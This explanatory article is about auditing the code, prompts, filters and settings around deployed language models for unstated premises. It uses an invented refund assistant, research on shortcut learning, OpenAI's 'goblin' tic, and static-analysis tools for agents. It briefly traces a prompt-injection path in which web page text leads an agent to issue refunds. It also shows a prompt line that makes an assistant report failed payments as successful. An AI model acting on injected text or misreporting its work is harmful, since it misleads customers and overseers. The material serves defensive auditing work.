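# Auditing the code, prompts, filters and configuration around deployed AI models for hidden assumptions

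## What surrounds a deployed model, and what a hidden assumption is

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, using billions of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. On its own it cannot look up an order, remember a customer or send money. Companies that deploy a model therefore surround it with ordinary software: code that assembles its input, standing instructions, filters, settings, connections to other programs, and the serving software that runs it. Together these form the wrapper, which is everything in the deployed system except the weights. Engineers more often call it a "harness" or "scaffold". *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the equation agent = model + harness, where an agent is a system that acts in steps as well as answering.

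*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what the wrapper around a model controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its records and when work stops. Changing the wrapper can improve results while the model stays the same, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), and presumably can also make them worse. Auditing a wrapper for hidden assumptions means searching it for premises it depends on that nobody has confirmed. When such a premise is false, the system fails, and tests of the model alone will not show why.

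### One request, from the customer's message to the log

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's refund assistant, "My kettle came cracked. I want my 40 back." Several programs process that message before it reaches the model, and several more process the model's reply. The order varies between products, but the following is typical.

The first component is the input filter, a rule or small classifier that blocks or reroutes messages, such as a list of forbidden phrases. Whoever wrote it had certain messages in mind, in a certain language and spelling, and may assume that real ones look similar. Developers may also assume that the filter checks messages it never receives. According to *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a newsletter article from Daily Dose of DS, OpenAI's software kit for building agents runs input filters on the first agent, output filters on the final output and tool filters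 on every tool call. A developer who splits one agent into two would therefore be wrong to assume that the input filter still inspects whatever reaches the second.

Next the wrapper places the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, ahead of the customer's message. The developer assumes that the model will follow these instructions. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of a conversational "reflection agent", gives some reason to doubt this. The agent challenged users at the same rate in two successive studies, although only the second study's prompt asked it to. Every instruction that did change the agent's behaviour was one that a reader could check from the output. A developer may also assume that wording which suits one company's model will suit another's. Opencode, an open-source coding agent, avoids this assumption by loading a different prompt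 profile for each provider (*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, 2026).

The wrapper then adds material that the customer never typed, such as the order record, the refund policy and notes from earlier conversations. The same part of the wrapper often summarises long conversations, because the model can take in only so much text at once (its context window). A developer might assume that the policy is current, that the order belongs to this customer, or that the summary keeps everything a later step will need. The assumption about the summary is easy to get wrong because the model's input may not show what was left out.

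Next, a router sends the assembled text to one of many servers. These may not all run the model that was tested, though someone building a refund assistant may assume they do because they never think about this step. Some providers save money by storing the weights at lower numerical precision, a technique called quantization. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) lists quantization among the mechanisms between a model and its user. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) describes retry logic that can switch to a different model after a failure. The substitute then runs with the prompt and limits tuned for the first model.

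On the server, the model scores every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next, and sampling software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The probability of token i is proportional to exp(z_i / T), where z_i is the token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. A low T makes the most likely token nearly certain, and a high T spreads the probability more evenly. Scoring and sampling repeat until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. This setup assumes that settings chosen for one model suit the next, and that a reply is complete once generation stops. Simple code that later processes the reply handles text cut off mid-sentence the same way as a complete reply.

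The reply may contain a tool call, which is a request for the wrapper to do something, such as look up an order or refund an amount. The wrapper does it and returns the result to the model, and this cycle can repeat many times. Ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time all succeed only about 90.4% of the time, according to the newsletter, whose calculation itself assumes that the steps fail independently. When handling tool calls, a developer could be assuming that a command which printed nothing has worked, or that another layer will stop a forbidden action. The location of that layer varies between products. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, contrasts OpenAI's Codex, where the operating system enforces safety, with Anthropic's Claude Code, where layers of review do. It also reports that the two designs have become more similar.

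Textbooks disagree about who checks the model's work. *What makes a harness a harness* includes a verifier, which tests whether the system has accomplished the task instead of relying on the model's claim that it has. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a harness that leaves reasoning wholly to the model and "does not second-guess model outputs". An engineer trained on the first description could join a team that uses the second and assume, without asking, that something verifies a refund.

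An output filter checks the final text before the customer sees it. Anyone who relies on it assumes that any harm will show in the text and that the text comes before the harm. The second assumption fails for a refund, because the money has already gone by the time the filter checks the text.

Last, the wrapper writes a log. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a thorough log, an append-only record of every model call, tool call and result that lets an engineer reconstruct a whole run. Many logs could hold much less, perhaps only the customer's message and the final reply. Anyone who investigates a fault from such a log assumes that the model saw the message as the customer typed it.

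Faults can also arise between parts that each work as intended. *Caught in the Cascade* (Neumann and Singh, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical mental-health chatbot. A user writes that they feel overwhelmed. The memory component retrieves recent messages about deadlines and late nights, the therapeutic guidelines switch to a workplace protocol, and the safety filter adds up the signals and escalates the case as potential burnout. An audit of the model would find that it recognises distress, and an audit of the finished application would show the intervention, but neither would show how a passing complaint became a high-priority case. Different companies often run the different parts, and each sees mostly its own. Because this is a position paper with an imagined case, it shows that such faults are possible but not how often they happen.

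### A test for hidden assumptions

All of these parts rest on premises, most of which are harmless. A hidden assumption is a premise that part of the system needs to be true in order to work as intended, and that nobody has stated, or that somebody has stated but nobody has checked. An auditor can identify one by asking whether the part would misbehave if the premise were false, and whether anything checks the premise. An out-of-date comment in code that never runs is not a hidden assumption, because the error does not affect how the system behaves. A payment address that the program confirms each time it starts is an assumption, but not a hidden one, because the program checks it. A check counts only if it tests the premise itself. For example, an automated test that uses an imitation of the payment service shows how the code behaves with the imitation, but does not check the address in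 the live system.

Premises escape notice in three ways, which call for different kinds of search:

- Nobody ever stated the premise. No phrase exists to search for, so a reviewer has to look at what the part does and ask what would break it.
- Somebody stated it in one part of the system, and a different part needs it. Each file may look fine alone, and the fault appears only to a reader who compares the two.
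- Somebody stated it as fact, in the right place, and nobody verified it. This is the easiest kind to find. It is also easy to believe, because it looks like documentation.

A premise can also be true when someone writes it and false a year later, even if nobody has edited it or made a mistake. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 engineering post that every component of a harness, or wrapper, "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". Its engineers had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end work early as it neared what it took to be the limit of its context window, so they built resets into the wrapper that cleared the context and passed notes to a fresh agent. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, mostly didn't end work early, and the engineer in charge removed the resets, which had been using extra time and tokens. Anthropic's sentence covers only premises about the model's weaknesses,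 but a wrapper also contains many others, about customers, payment services and the rest of its own code.

### Where the idea comes from

Software engineers ran into this long before language models. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) described how their group at Carnegie Mellon University built Aesop, which generates design tools for software architects, from four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a system for broadcasting events between programs, and a code generator for calls between programs. All four had been used in several earlier projects, and the group had the source code. The group expected the work to take six months and one person-year, but it took two years and nearly five person-years. The result was also slow, and an Aesop environment with hardly any tools in it took about three minutes to start.

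Garlan and colleagues traced virtually all of the trouble to conflicting assumptions among the parts. The makers of the event broadcaster assumed every program would have a graphical interface and built its messaging on a graphics library, so even a compiler with no interface had to include that library. The database suited tools that connected to it but not to one another. When Aesop's tools cooperated, the database treated this as a conflict and blocked transactions, so the group wrote its own transaction manager. Three of the packages had their own event loops (the code that waits for something to happen and passes control to whatever should respond), and no two were compatible.

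They sorted the assumptions into four groups: those about the components, the connections between them, the overall layout, and the order in which the system is built. These groups fit AI wrappers fairly well. For example, an input filter that runs only on the first agent depends on an assumption about layout. They wrote that the packages' makers were "neither lazy, stupid, nor malicious"; engineers had no convention for writing such assumptions down. Fourteen years later, a follow-up by Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) still found architectural documentation "impoverished at best" and added newer difficulties, such as judging how far components can trust one another and handling systems that reconfigure themselves while running. All this evidence comes from one project, described by the people whose schedule it badly delayed, so it cannot show how common such mismatches are.

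*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) brought the argument to machine learning. Technical debt is the later maintenance work that results from building quickly. The paper's examples, such as spam marking and ad selection, are dated, but several of its warnings still apply. Sculley and colleagues wrote that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data in and out of general-purpose packages and can lock in assumptions. These percentages are an illustration based on experience at Google, not a measurement. They also observed that lines of configuration can far outnumber lines of ordinary code, while engineers treat configuration as an afterthought. A manually set threshold, such as the score above which a message counts as spam, may be wrong once the model updates. Other programs may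 be reading the model's output from a log without its owners' knowledge.

In one of their cases, by contrast, a model trains on a slightly wrong input signal and fits itself to the error. When another team corrects the signal, the model's predictions suddenly shift. The predictions depended on the signal being wrong, but no file states that assumption.

### The refund assistant

Everything about the shop with the cracked kettle is invented. It began in the United States and has since opened in Canada. Its assistant contains six hidden assumptions.

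1. The input filter's blocklist holds phrases that fraudsters use, all of them in English. A customer in Montreal can send the same phrases in French and the filter passes them. Nobody ever stated that customers write in English.
2. The system prompt instructs the model to treat a command with no output as successful. When the payment service fails silently, the assistant tells the customer that the money is on its way. Real products do contain such lines: Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, quote one that tells the model to "assume the terminal executed the command successfully and proceed".
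3. The prompt also promises that refunds will follow the customer's saved preferences. But the summariser that condenses long conversations fills in a form with fields for the order number, the complaint and the status, and has no field for preferences. One part states the premise and another part needs it.
4. A configuration file switches off the step in which customers confirm a refund, beside a comment that the payment endpoint (the address to which refund orders go) is a test copy. It was, until launch. The comment still states it as fact.
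5. A setting ends every reply at 300 tokens. Someone chose the number for an earlier model, which answered in two sentences. The present model explains the policy first and puts the return address last, where the limit cuts it off. No note records why the limit is 300.
6. The model has learned to read a bare price as US dollars. No prompt, setting or line of code mentions it.

The customer with the kettle lives in Toronto, paid 40 Canadian dollars, and has a saved preference for store credit. She argues long enough for the summariser to run and drop the preference. The model then calls the refund tool for 40 US dollars, to her card. A confirmation step would have shown her the currency and the destination, but the fourth assumption led to its removal, so that fault hides the other two. A log of tool calls would show an ordinary, successful refund.

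The first five are written assumptions. Each is in a text or a setting (for the summariser, a form with a missing field) that a reviewer can find, compare with last month's version, and change or delete. The sixth is a learned assumption, a regularity that the model absorbed in training and acts on. It is in the weights and shows mainly in the model's behaviour. The shop could add to the prompt that all Canadian prices are in Canadian dollars, and that might well work. But the assumption would still be in the weights, and the shop would be relying on the model to follow the new instruction every time.

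## How learned assumptions differ from written ones

A short formula helps to keep track of where each of the refund assistant's assumptions is. For a single call to the model, the reply is

y = f(T(x; c); w)

Here x is what the user typed, c is the prompts and settings, and T is the surrounding code (not the temperature), which combines x and c into the text that the model reads. The model's weights are w, f is the computation it performs with them, and y is its reply. Written assumptions are in c or T, and learned assumptions are in w.

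This leaves out the code that handles the reply, which can also contain written assumptions. T can contain learned assumptions too, because an input filter may be a classifier with its own weights. But c, T and w are separate inputs, so an auditor who controls all three can change one, keep the others fixed and see how y changes.

| | Written assumption | Learned assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In a prompt, a setting or a line of code | In the weights, spread over many numbers that also do other work |
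| Author and date | Somebody (or some program) wrote it on a particular day | No author, and at best a rough stage of training |
| Removal | Delete the text | Retrain the model, or add an instruction that works against the habit |
| Discovery | Read the files, search them, compare versions | Try inputs that break the regularity and watch the output |
| Spread | People copy the text into other files | Every product that uses the weights has it, and later models can pick it up by training on the outputs |

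The most important practical difference is probably that written assumptions are easier to remove cleanly. Deleting a prompt line leaves exactly the system that would have existed without it, unless the wrapper has stored replies that the model wrote under it. Nobody can delete a learned assumption from w this way, because the numbers that make the model read a price with no currency as dollars also contribute to much else. Retraining can therefore have side effects. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 124 misleading patterns. Extra training on artificial examples made the models better at handling misleading patterns that the training had not covered, but worsened their overall performance.

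The row on authors and dates is slightly oversimplified. A prompt line has a traceable author only if somebody kept the history, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, describe prompts as changing often, with little version control. Researchers can also sometimes roughly date a learned trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used copies of a model saved at different stages of training. From each copy, the researchers extracted a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activity associated with a trait. They then applied that vector to a finished model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO, and had a judge score how much more of the trait appeared.

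For the trait "evil", vectors from before 2.9 trillion tokens of training had mostly weak and statistically uncertain effects, while every later one had a clear effect. For sycophancy, the vector from the earliest copy tested, at 210 billion tokens, already worked. This kind of dating is therefore only accurate to within hundreds of billions of tokens, and it shows when a usable vector first appears, which may not be when the trait formed. It also requires saved copies from training, which a company renting a closed model will not have.

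### Where learned assumptions come from

Researchers studied learned assumptions under other names before most people had used a chatbot. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in more challenging conditions, such as real use. In the paper's simplest example, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their locations instead of the shapes themselves.

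At least three rules fit the training pictures: judge by shape, judge by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). An ordinary test set is a random sample from the same collection as the training data, so all three rules pass it. Only a test that differs systematically from the training data can tell them apart, for example one that randomises the size or position of the shapes. The table therefore gives very different methods for finding written and learned assumptions. A reviewer can find a written rule about corners by reading it, but finding the learned one requires someone to think of moving the stars.

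The same thing happened with a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays. It worked well at several hospitals but surprisingly badly at new ones. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. They also describe a hiring tool at Amazon that preferred men. Removing the applicants' names did not help, because the model inferred gender from other details, such as the name of an all-women's college. Deleting a suspect input edits x or T, but the model can still apply the learned assumption using plenty of other evidence.

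Faults in the data can teach a model shortcuts. If doctors draw ink marks around the skin lesions they suspect, a network trained on those photographs can learn to look for ink. But D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models with identical training often have different defects. They argue that the data therefore can't be the full explanation. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on ordinary held-out tests.

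A standard epidemic model shows how this works. Let β be the rate at which infected people transmit a disease and D the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.45 and D = 4. Yet the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 12%. A program that fits both numbers to the early data will return whichever matching pair is closest to its starting guess.

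D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in the random seed (the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices). The copies scored almost the same on the standard ImageNet test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images.

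They also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them matched human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then checked how closely each version's associations between professions and gender followed US employment statistics, and those correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Nobody decided how strongly a given version would associate nurses with women. The differences between versions came from random numbers used in training. A company therefore can't assume that a retrained model with the same benchmark score has the same learned assumptions as its predecessor.

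*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models much larger than BERT, which had 340 million weights, still have this problem, at least in part. The researchers trained OLMo-2 models of up to 13 billion weights on 21,606 artificial examples, in which each kind of fact (such as which country a place is in) always came in its own grammatical pattern. The instruction-tuned 13-billion-weight model completed 94% of the facts correctly in their familiar pattern, but only 40% when the same facts were put into a pattern that belonged to another subject. When the researchers kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with their antonyms, which should change the answer, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time.

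The researchers planted that pattern and made it far more regular than it would be in ordinary text. They report signs of the same reliance in models they had not modified, including Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o, but the size of the effect varies by model. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, switching patterns lowered OLMo-2-7B's score from 0.61 to 0.46 but Llama-4-Maverick's only from 0.84 to 0.81.

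*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) concludes that misleading correlations undermine the detection of false statements. It varied the strength of these correlations and tested common detectors, including ones based on the model's confidence and its internal activity. A model may therefore not appear unsure to an auditor when it relies on a shortcut. Safety training can also be a source of shortcuts. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) links training that defends agents against attacks to shortcuts that leave them unable to do basic tasks.

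*UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for programs that sort text into categories. A language model reads batches of training examples and proposes surface patterns that recur but should be irrelevant to the task. For each pattern, it also writes an expression that is true or false of any text, such as whether the text contains a certain word. Researchers can then test whether the classifier depends on the pattern. This gives auditors a written description of a learned regularity, which is very useful, but deleting the description does not change w. The method also needs the training examples, which few customers of a closed model can see.

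### Why a prompt is a mixed case

A line in a prompt counts as written because it is outside the model's weights, but its effect depends on those weights. Training determines how the model interprets the line and fills in whatever the developer left out.

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that their prompts don't state. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), such as that a travel assistant should warn about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task, and they checked how often three models met the stated and unstated ones. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations.

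A developer who sees the assistant warn about the weather might reasonably leave out an instruction to do so. The prompt then depends on a learned habit, and no text records the dependence. Such habits can easily break when the model is updated. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt did not ask for it. These models are old, and newer ones may well infer more unstated requirements correctly, but they would still be guessing what this developer wants.

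Writing every assumption into the prompt can make models perform worse. In the same study, performance fell by as much as 19% as the prompts grew longer, because the models struggled to follow many requirements at once. The models also met 65.2% of the requirements from developers' existing prompts without being told to. Deleting one of those requirements from a prompt would appear to change nothing, which can mislead an auditor, because the system would then rely on a learned assumption instead of the written one.

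A prompt line such as "be concise" rests on the assumption that the model would otherwise write too much, which can stop being true when the model changes. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6 Astra describes a model that tends towards detailed, formatted answers, while its guide for GPT-6.2 Astra describes one that is more concise by default, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. OpenAI therefore suggests that developers who switch review such lines.

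Provencher writes in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, a post for OpenAI's developers, that people who have used coding agents for a year have probably accumulated instructions they wrote to steer older models. One example in a Korean summary of the post, *OpenAI Codex 팀이 권하는 GPT-6 Astra 전환 준비* (2026), is a prohibition that somebody added because a model had acted without permission. The prohibition stays in the files after that model is no longer used. OpenAI similarly cautions that its own sample prompts address behaviour it observed in GPT-6 Astra, and that developers should evaluate them with whatever model they choose.

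### A two-by-two test

In this invented example, a company's support assistant has the line "Keep answers short" in its prompt. The company replaces the old model with a new one that is already brief, then measures the share of customers' questions that the assistant resolves with and without the line.

| | Without the line | With the line | Effect of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 70% | 0 |
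| New model | 78% | 72% | −6 |
| Effect of the new model | +8 | +2 | |

The main effect of the line is its average effect over the two models: (0 − 6) / 2 = −3 points. The main effect of the new model is its average effect with and without the line: (8 + 2) / 2 = +5 points. The interaction is the difference between the line's effect on the new model and its effect on the old one: −6 − 0 = −6 points. (Some textbooks halve this figure.)

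Without an interaction, the effects would add up. The new model gains 8 points and the line doesn't change the old model's score, so the two together should give 70 + 8 + 0 = 78%, but the company gets 72%. Neither change explains the missing 6 points by itself, because the line was harmless with the old model and the new model does better than the old one with or without the line. The loss occurs only when an instruction that assumes a wordy model is given to a model that has learned to be brief. The main effects are little help here, because the line's average effect is a loss of 3 points, while the actual losses are 0 for the old model and 6 for the new one.

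The company might not notice. If it swaps the models without changing the prompt, it sees an increase from 70% to 72% and concludes that the upgrade went well. Testing the old model without the line would not have helped either, because the results would have shown no difference.

A real test would need about 850 separate questions in each of the four cells to just distinguish an interaction of −6 points from zero at the usual 95% level. With 100 per cell, the standard error of the interaction is about 9 points, so a result of −6 could easily be noise. Using the same questions in every cell should reduce the number needed.

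### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal tic that went from a prompt into the weights and then back into a prompt. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

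Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt described a playful and enthusiastic mentor, and the passages OpenAI has published from that prompt don't mention any creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". By those figures, the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as the average response without that personality.

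An auditor who stopped there would have blamed the prompt. OpenAI then examined its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a reward signal scores the model's answers and the weights are adjusted to favour high-scoring ones. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, unintentionally favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score them higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

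OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but its researchers found that mentions of the creatures without the prompt rose during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. Some of the model's answers were then used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and this could reinforce the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

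OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality prompt.

OpenAI added a line to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that the line forbids the model to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless this is unambiguously relevant to the user's query. A Czech article, cdr.cz's *Zákaz trollů, goblinů a holubů*, adds that the ban appeared twice in the prompt and was missing from the instructions for older models in the same file. For users who want the goblins back, OpenAI also published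 a short command that starts Codex with the ban deleted. Removing the model's habit of mentioning creatures took more work than deleting the line, because it meant changing the reward and the data and then training another model.

The evidence that the habit is in the weights seems good. Mint reports that LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous models, had no such ban in place and also saw more creature words from GPT-5.5. The evidence about the cause is weaker because it comes only from OpenAI, which does not report running the direct test of training the same model again without the Nerdy reward. The explanation also accounts better for how the habit grew than for how it began, since a reward can only favour mentions of goblins that the model already produces.

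The ban is a new written assumption that the model behind Codex mentions goblins too often. If OpenAI's changes to the training data work, that assumption will be false for some later model, and someone will have to remember why the line is there.

### When models write prompts and prompts shape models

A sceptic could say that the goblin example undermines the distinction between written and learned assumptions. The habit started under a prompt, entered the weights through training and then reappeared in another prompt. Models also write prompts now. If one model writes the text in c, and the next model is trained on replies produced under c, perhaps it makes little sense to call one assumption written and another learned.

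Written assumptions can come from a program rather than a person. Yang and colleagues built a program that chooses which requirements a prompt should state and leaves out those the model already meets. Its prompts could be 43% shorter. No person decided on those omissions, and each relies on how one particular model behaves. Similarly, a model that treats prices with no stated currency as US dollars might write a prompt for another model in which every example is in dollars. In such cases the "author" in the table is a program, and the assumption has spread from one model's weights into another system's text. It may then be unclear where the assumption came from or who is to blame for it.

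Learned and written assumptions differ in where they are now stored, and therefore in what will remove them. An engineer can delete a prompt even if a model wrote it, but a habit that began with a prompt stays in the weights after the prompt is gone. OpenAI could discover that the habit of mentioning goblins had spread beyond the Nerdy personality only because it could run the same weights with and without that personality's prompt. That comparison would have been impossible if learned and written assumptions had really merged.

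Some components, such as adapters, have features of both learned and written assumptions. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that an engineer can attach to a model to change its behaviour. The engineer can delete it as exactly as a line in a prompt, but nobody can read it to see what it assumes. An auditor therefore has to check separately whether an adapter's assumptions can be found and whether they can be removed.

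A more common difficulty is that the auditor doesn't control the model's weights. Yang and colleagues point out that providers sometimes update a model without telling the developers who build on it. A developer who tests a prompt on Monday, then deletes a line and tests it again on Tuesday, may unknowingly compare two different models and attribute the effects of the update to the deleted line.

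## Analysing source code and configuration

Even a company that rents its model can read its own wrapper, which stays the same until somebody edits it. Static analysis means examining code, settings or prompts without running the system. People can do this by reading, but a coding agent may have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, so auditors also use programs that search for patterns known to cause problems.

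Suppose the shop's refund assistant contains the following simplified program. The assistant can issue refunds and read web pages, for instance to look up a parcel. Two of its settings are at the end.

```
1   history = [system_prompt, customer_message]
2   reply = ask_model(history)
3   while reply.has_tool_call:
4       args = reply.tool_call.args
5       if reply.tool_call.name == "read_page":
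6           result = fetch(args.address)
7       else:
8           result = run_command("refund " + args.order + " " + args.amount)
9       history.add(result)
10      reply = ask_model(history)
11  return reply.text

settings:
12  folders_assistant_may_change: all
13  confirm_refund: no      # payment endpoint is a test copy
```

The function `run_command` passes a line of text to the operating system, which executes it.

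### How the techniques work

The simplest technique is pattern matching on a syntax tree. A parser uses the grammar of the code to turn line 8 into a small tree, with an assignment at the top, a call to `run_command` below it, and below that a combination of fixed text and two variables. An auditor can write a rule that matches any call to `run_command` whose argument is not entirely fixed text. The rule matches line 8 but not a harmless call such as `run_command("restart")`. It also skips comments that mention the command, which an ordinary text search would return. The match exposes the assumption that the order number and the amount have the form the programmer expected. But the rule does not check where the two values came from, so it would also match if they came from the shop's own database.

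Data-flow analysis, often called taint tracking, also shows where data came from. The auditor names the sources, where untrusted data enters, and the sinks, which are actions that untrusted data should not control. A variable is tainted if it comes straight from a source or if the program computes it from another tainted variable. A sanitiser removes the taint by checking or cleaning the data. If the model's replies and the contents of web pages are sources and `run_command` is a sink, the analyser reports that the taint passes from `reply` at line 2 to `args` at line 4 and then to the command at line 8.

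A longer path starts at a web page. The page's text enters `result` at line 6 and `history` at line 9, the model reads it at line 10, and the model's next reply can order a refund at line 8. The program is safe only if tool output is trustworthy, and nothing checks that it is. An ordinary analyser may stop tracing this path at line 10, because `ask_model` sends a request to another computer, where the analyser has no code to follow. Someone has to add a rule that text sent to a model can affect its reply.

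Sanitisers can also hide an assumption. If the shop adds a check that `args.order` looks like an order number, the taint and the warning both disappear, even though the code still doesn't verify that the order belongs to this customer.

The loop at line 3 repeats as long as the model's output includes a tool call. The programmer assumed the loop would end, but only the model's output can end it. An analyser can search for loops that repeat a model call with no limit on turns, time or cost.

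A checker reads the settings file as structured data and compares each value with a list of risky ones. It can flag line 12, which rests on the assumption that the assistant needs this permission. The code suggests it does not, since nothing in the code edits files directly. The checker can also flag line 13 for switching off a confirmation, but it cannot determine whether the comment beside that line is still true.

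### Rules written for agents

Recall and precision measure how well such tools work. Recall is the share of real flaws that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct.

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a tool that combines pattern matching, taint tracking and configuration checks to analyse agents written in Python. The tool treats a model's output as an untrusted source. It also scans the settings files that connect agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, and flags problems such as overly broad file access and missing authentication. It tracks data only within a single function, so it cannot detect whether another function has already checked a value.

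The tool gives each finding a confidence score, which starts at 0.90 inside functions that the model can call and at 0.55 elsewhere. If the tool recognises a sanitiser, it multiplies the score by 0.2, which lowers 0.90 to 0.18, and it suppresses any finding below 0.30. It counts Python's `isinstance()` as a sanitiser, although that function checks only a value's type. An order number confirmed to be text can still be unsafe. A type check could therefore hide a real flaw, unless one of the tool's other adjustments raises the score again.

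Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 known flaws in a benchmark of 22 code samples and gave 6 false alarms, for 95% recall and 87% precision. Two general security scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 of the flaws, with no false alarms. (The paper gives Bandit's recall as 29.7%, but 11 out of 42 is 26.2%.) Much of the gap comes from what the tools cover. Semgrep found none of the ten flaws in MCP settings and one of the twelve exposed credentials. The researchers who built Agent Audit also built the benchmark, so the tool's recall on other people's code is probably lower.

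In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 446 public advisories about security flaws in OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, along with the affected code from before each fix. They wrote a set of rules, called ClawAudit, using only the 229 advisories published before 1 April 2026. They collected the other 217 after finishing the rules and tested ClawAudit on them once, so they could not have tailored it to those flaws.

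ClawAudit provides rules for two existing tools, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep matches templates against the syntax tree, while CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries on it. The difference matters most when a rule has to detect a missing check. Suppose a function opens a file and should first confirm that the file is in a permitted folder. A Semgrep rule lists known safe wrappers and excludes code directly inside one of them. A CodeQL query can search all the calls in the surrounding function for the name of a known check, so it also recognises a check several lines away. The table gives the share of flaws that each tool found, first with its standard rules and then with ClawAudit's rules added.

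| | Semgrep | Semgrep + ClawAudit | CodeQL | CodeQL + ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later advisories (217) | 21.7% | 66.8% | 13.8% | 75.1% |
| Following symbolic links (15) | 0% | 86.7% | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Bypassed authorisation (77) | 23.4% | 58.4% | 9.1% | 80.5% |
| Incomplete blocklist (16) | 12.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% |

The lower three rows cover both periods, so they include flaws that the researchers used to write the rules. Semgrep's standard set has about 2,815 rules, yet it missed every flaw involving symbolic links, which are files that redirect to other files. The researchers attribute this to the standard rules' focus on conventional web applications, whereas agents do things like assemble prompts and load add-ons. The new rules' recall on the later advisories stayed within four points of their recall on the earlier ones. The new rules therefore seem to work on new flaws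 in OpenClaw, but nobody has shown that they work on other agents.

The recall figures are generous because the study counted a flaw as found if the tool gave any warning in a file that the fix later changed, even if the warning was unrelated to the flaw. It did not run the rules on comparable files without flaws, so it is unclear how many of the successes are coincidences.

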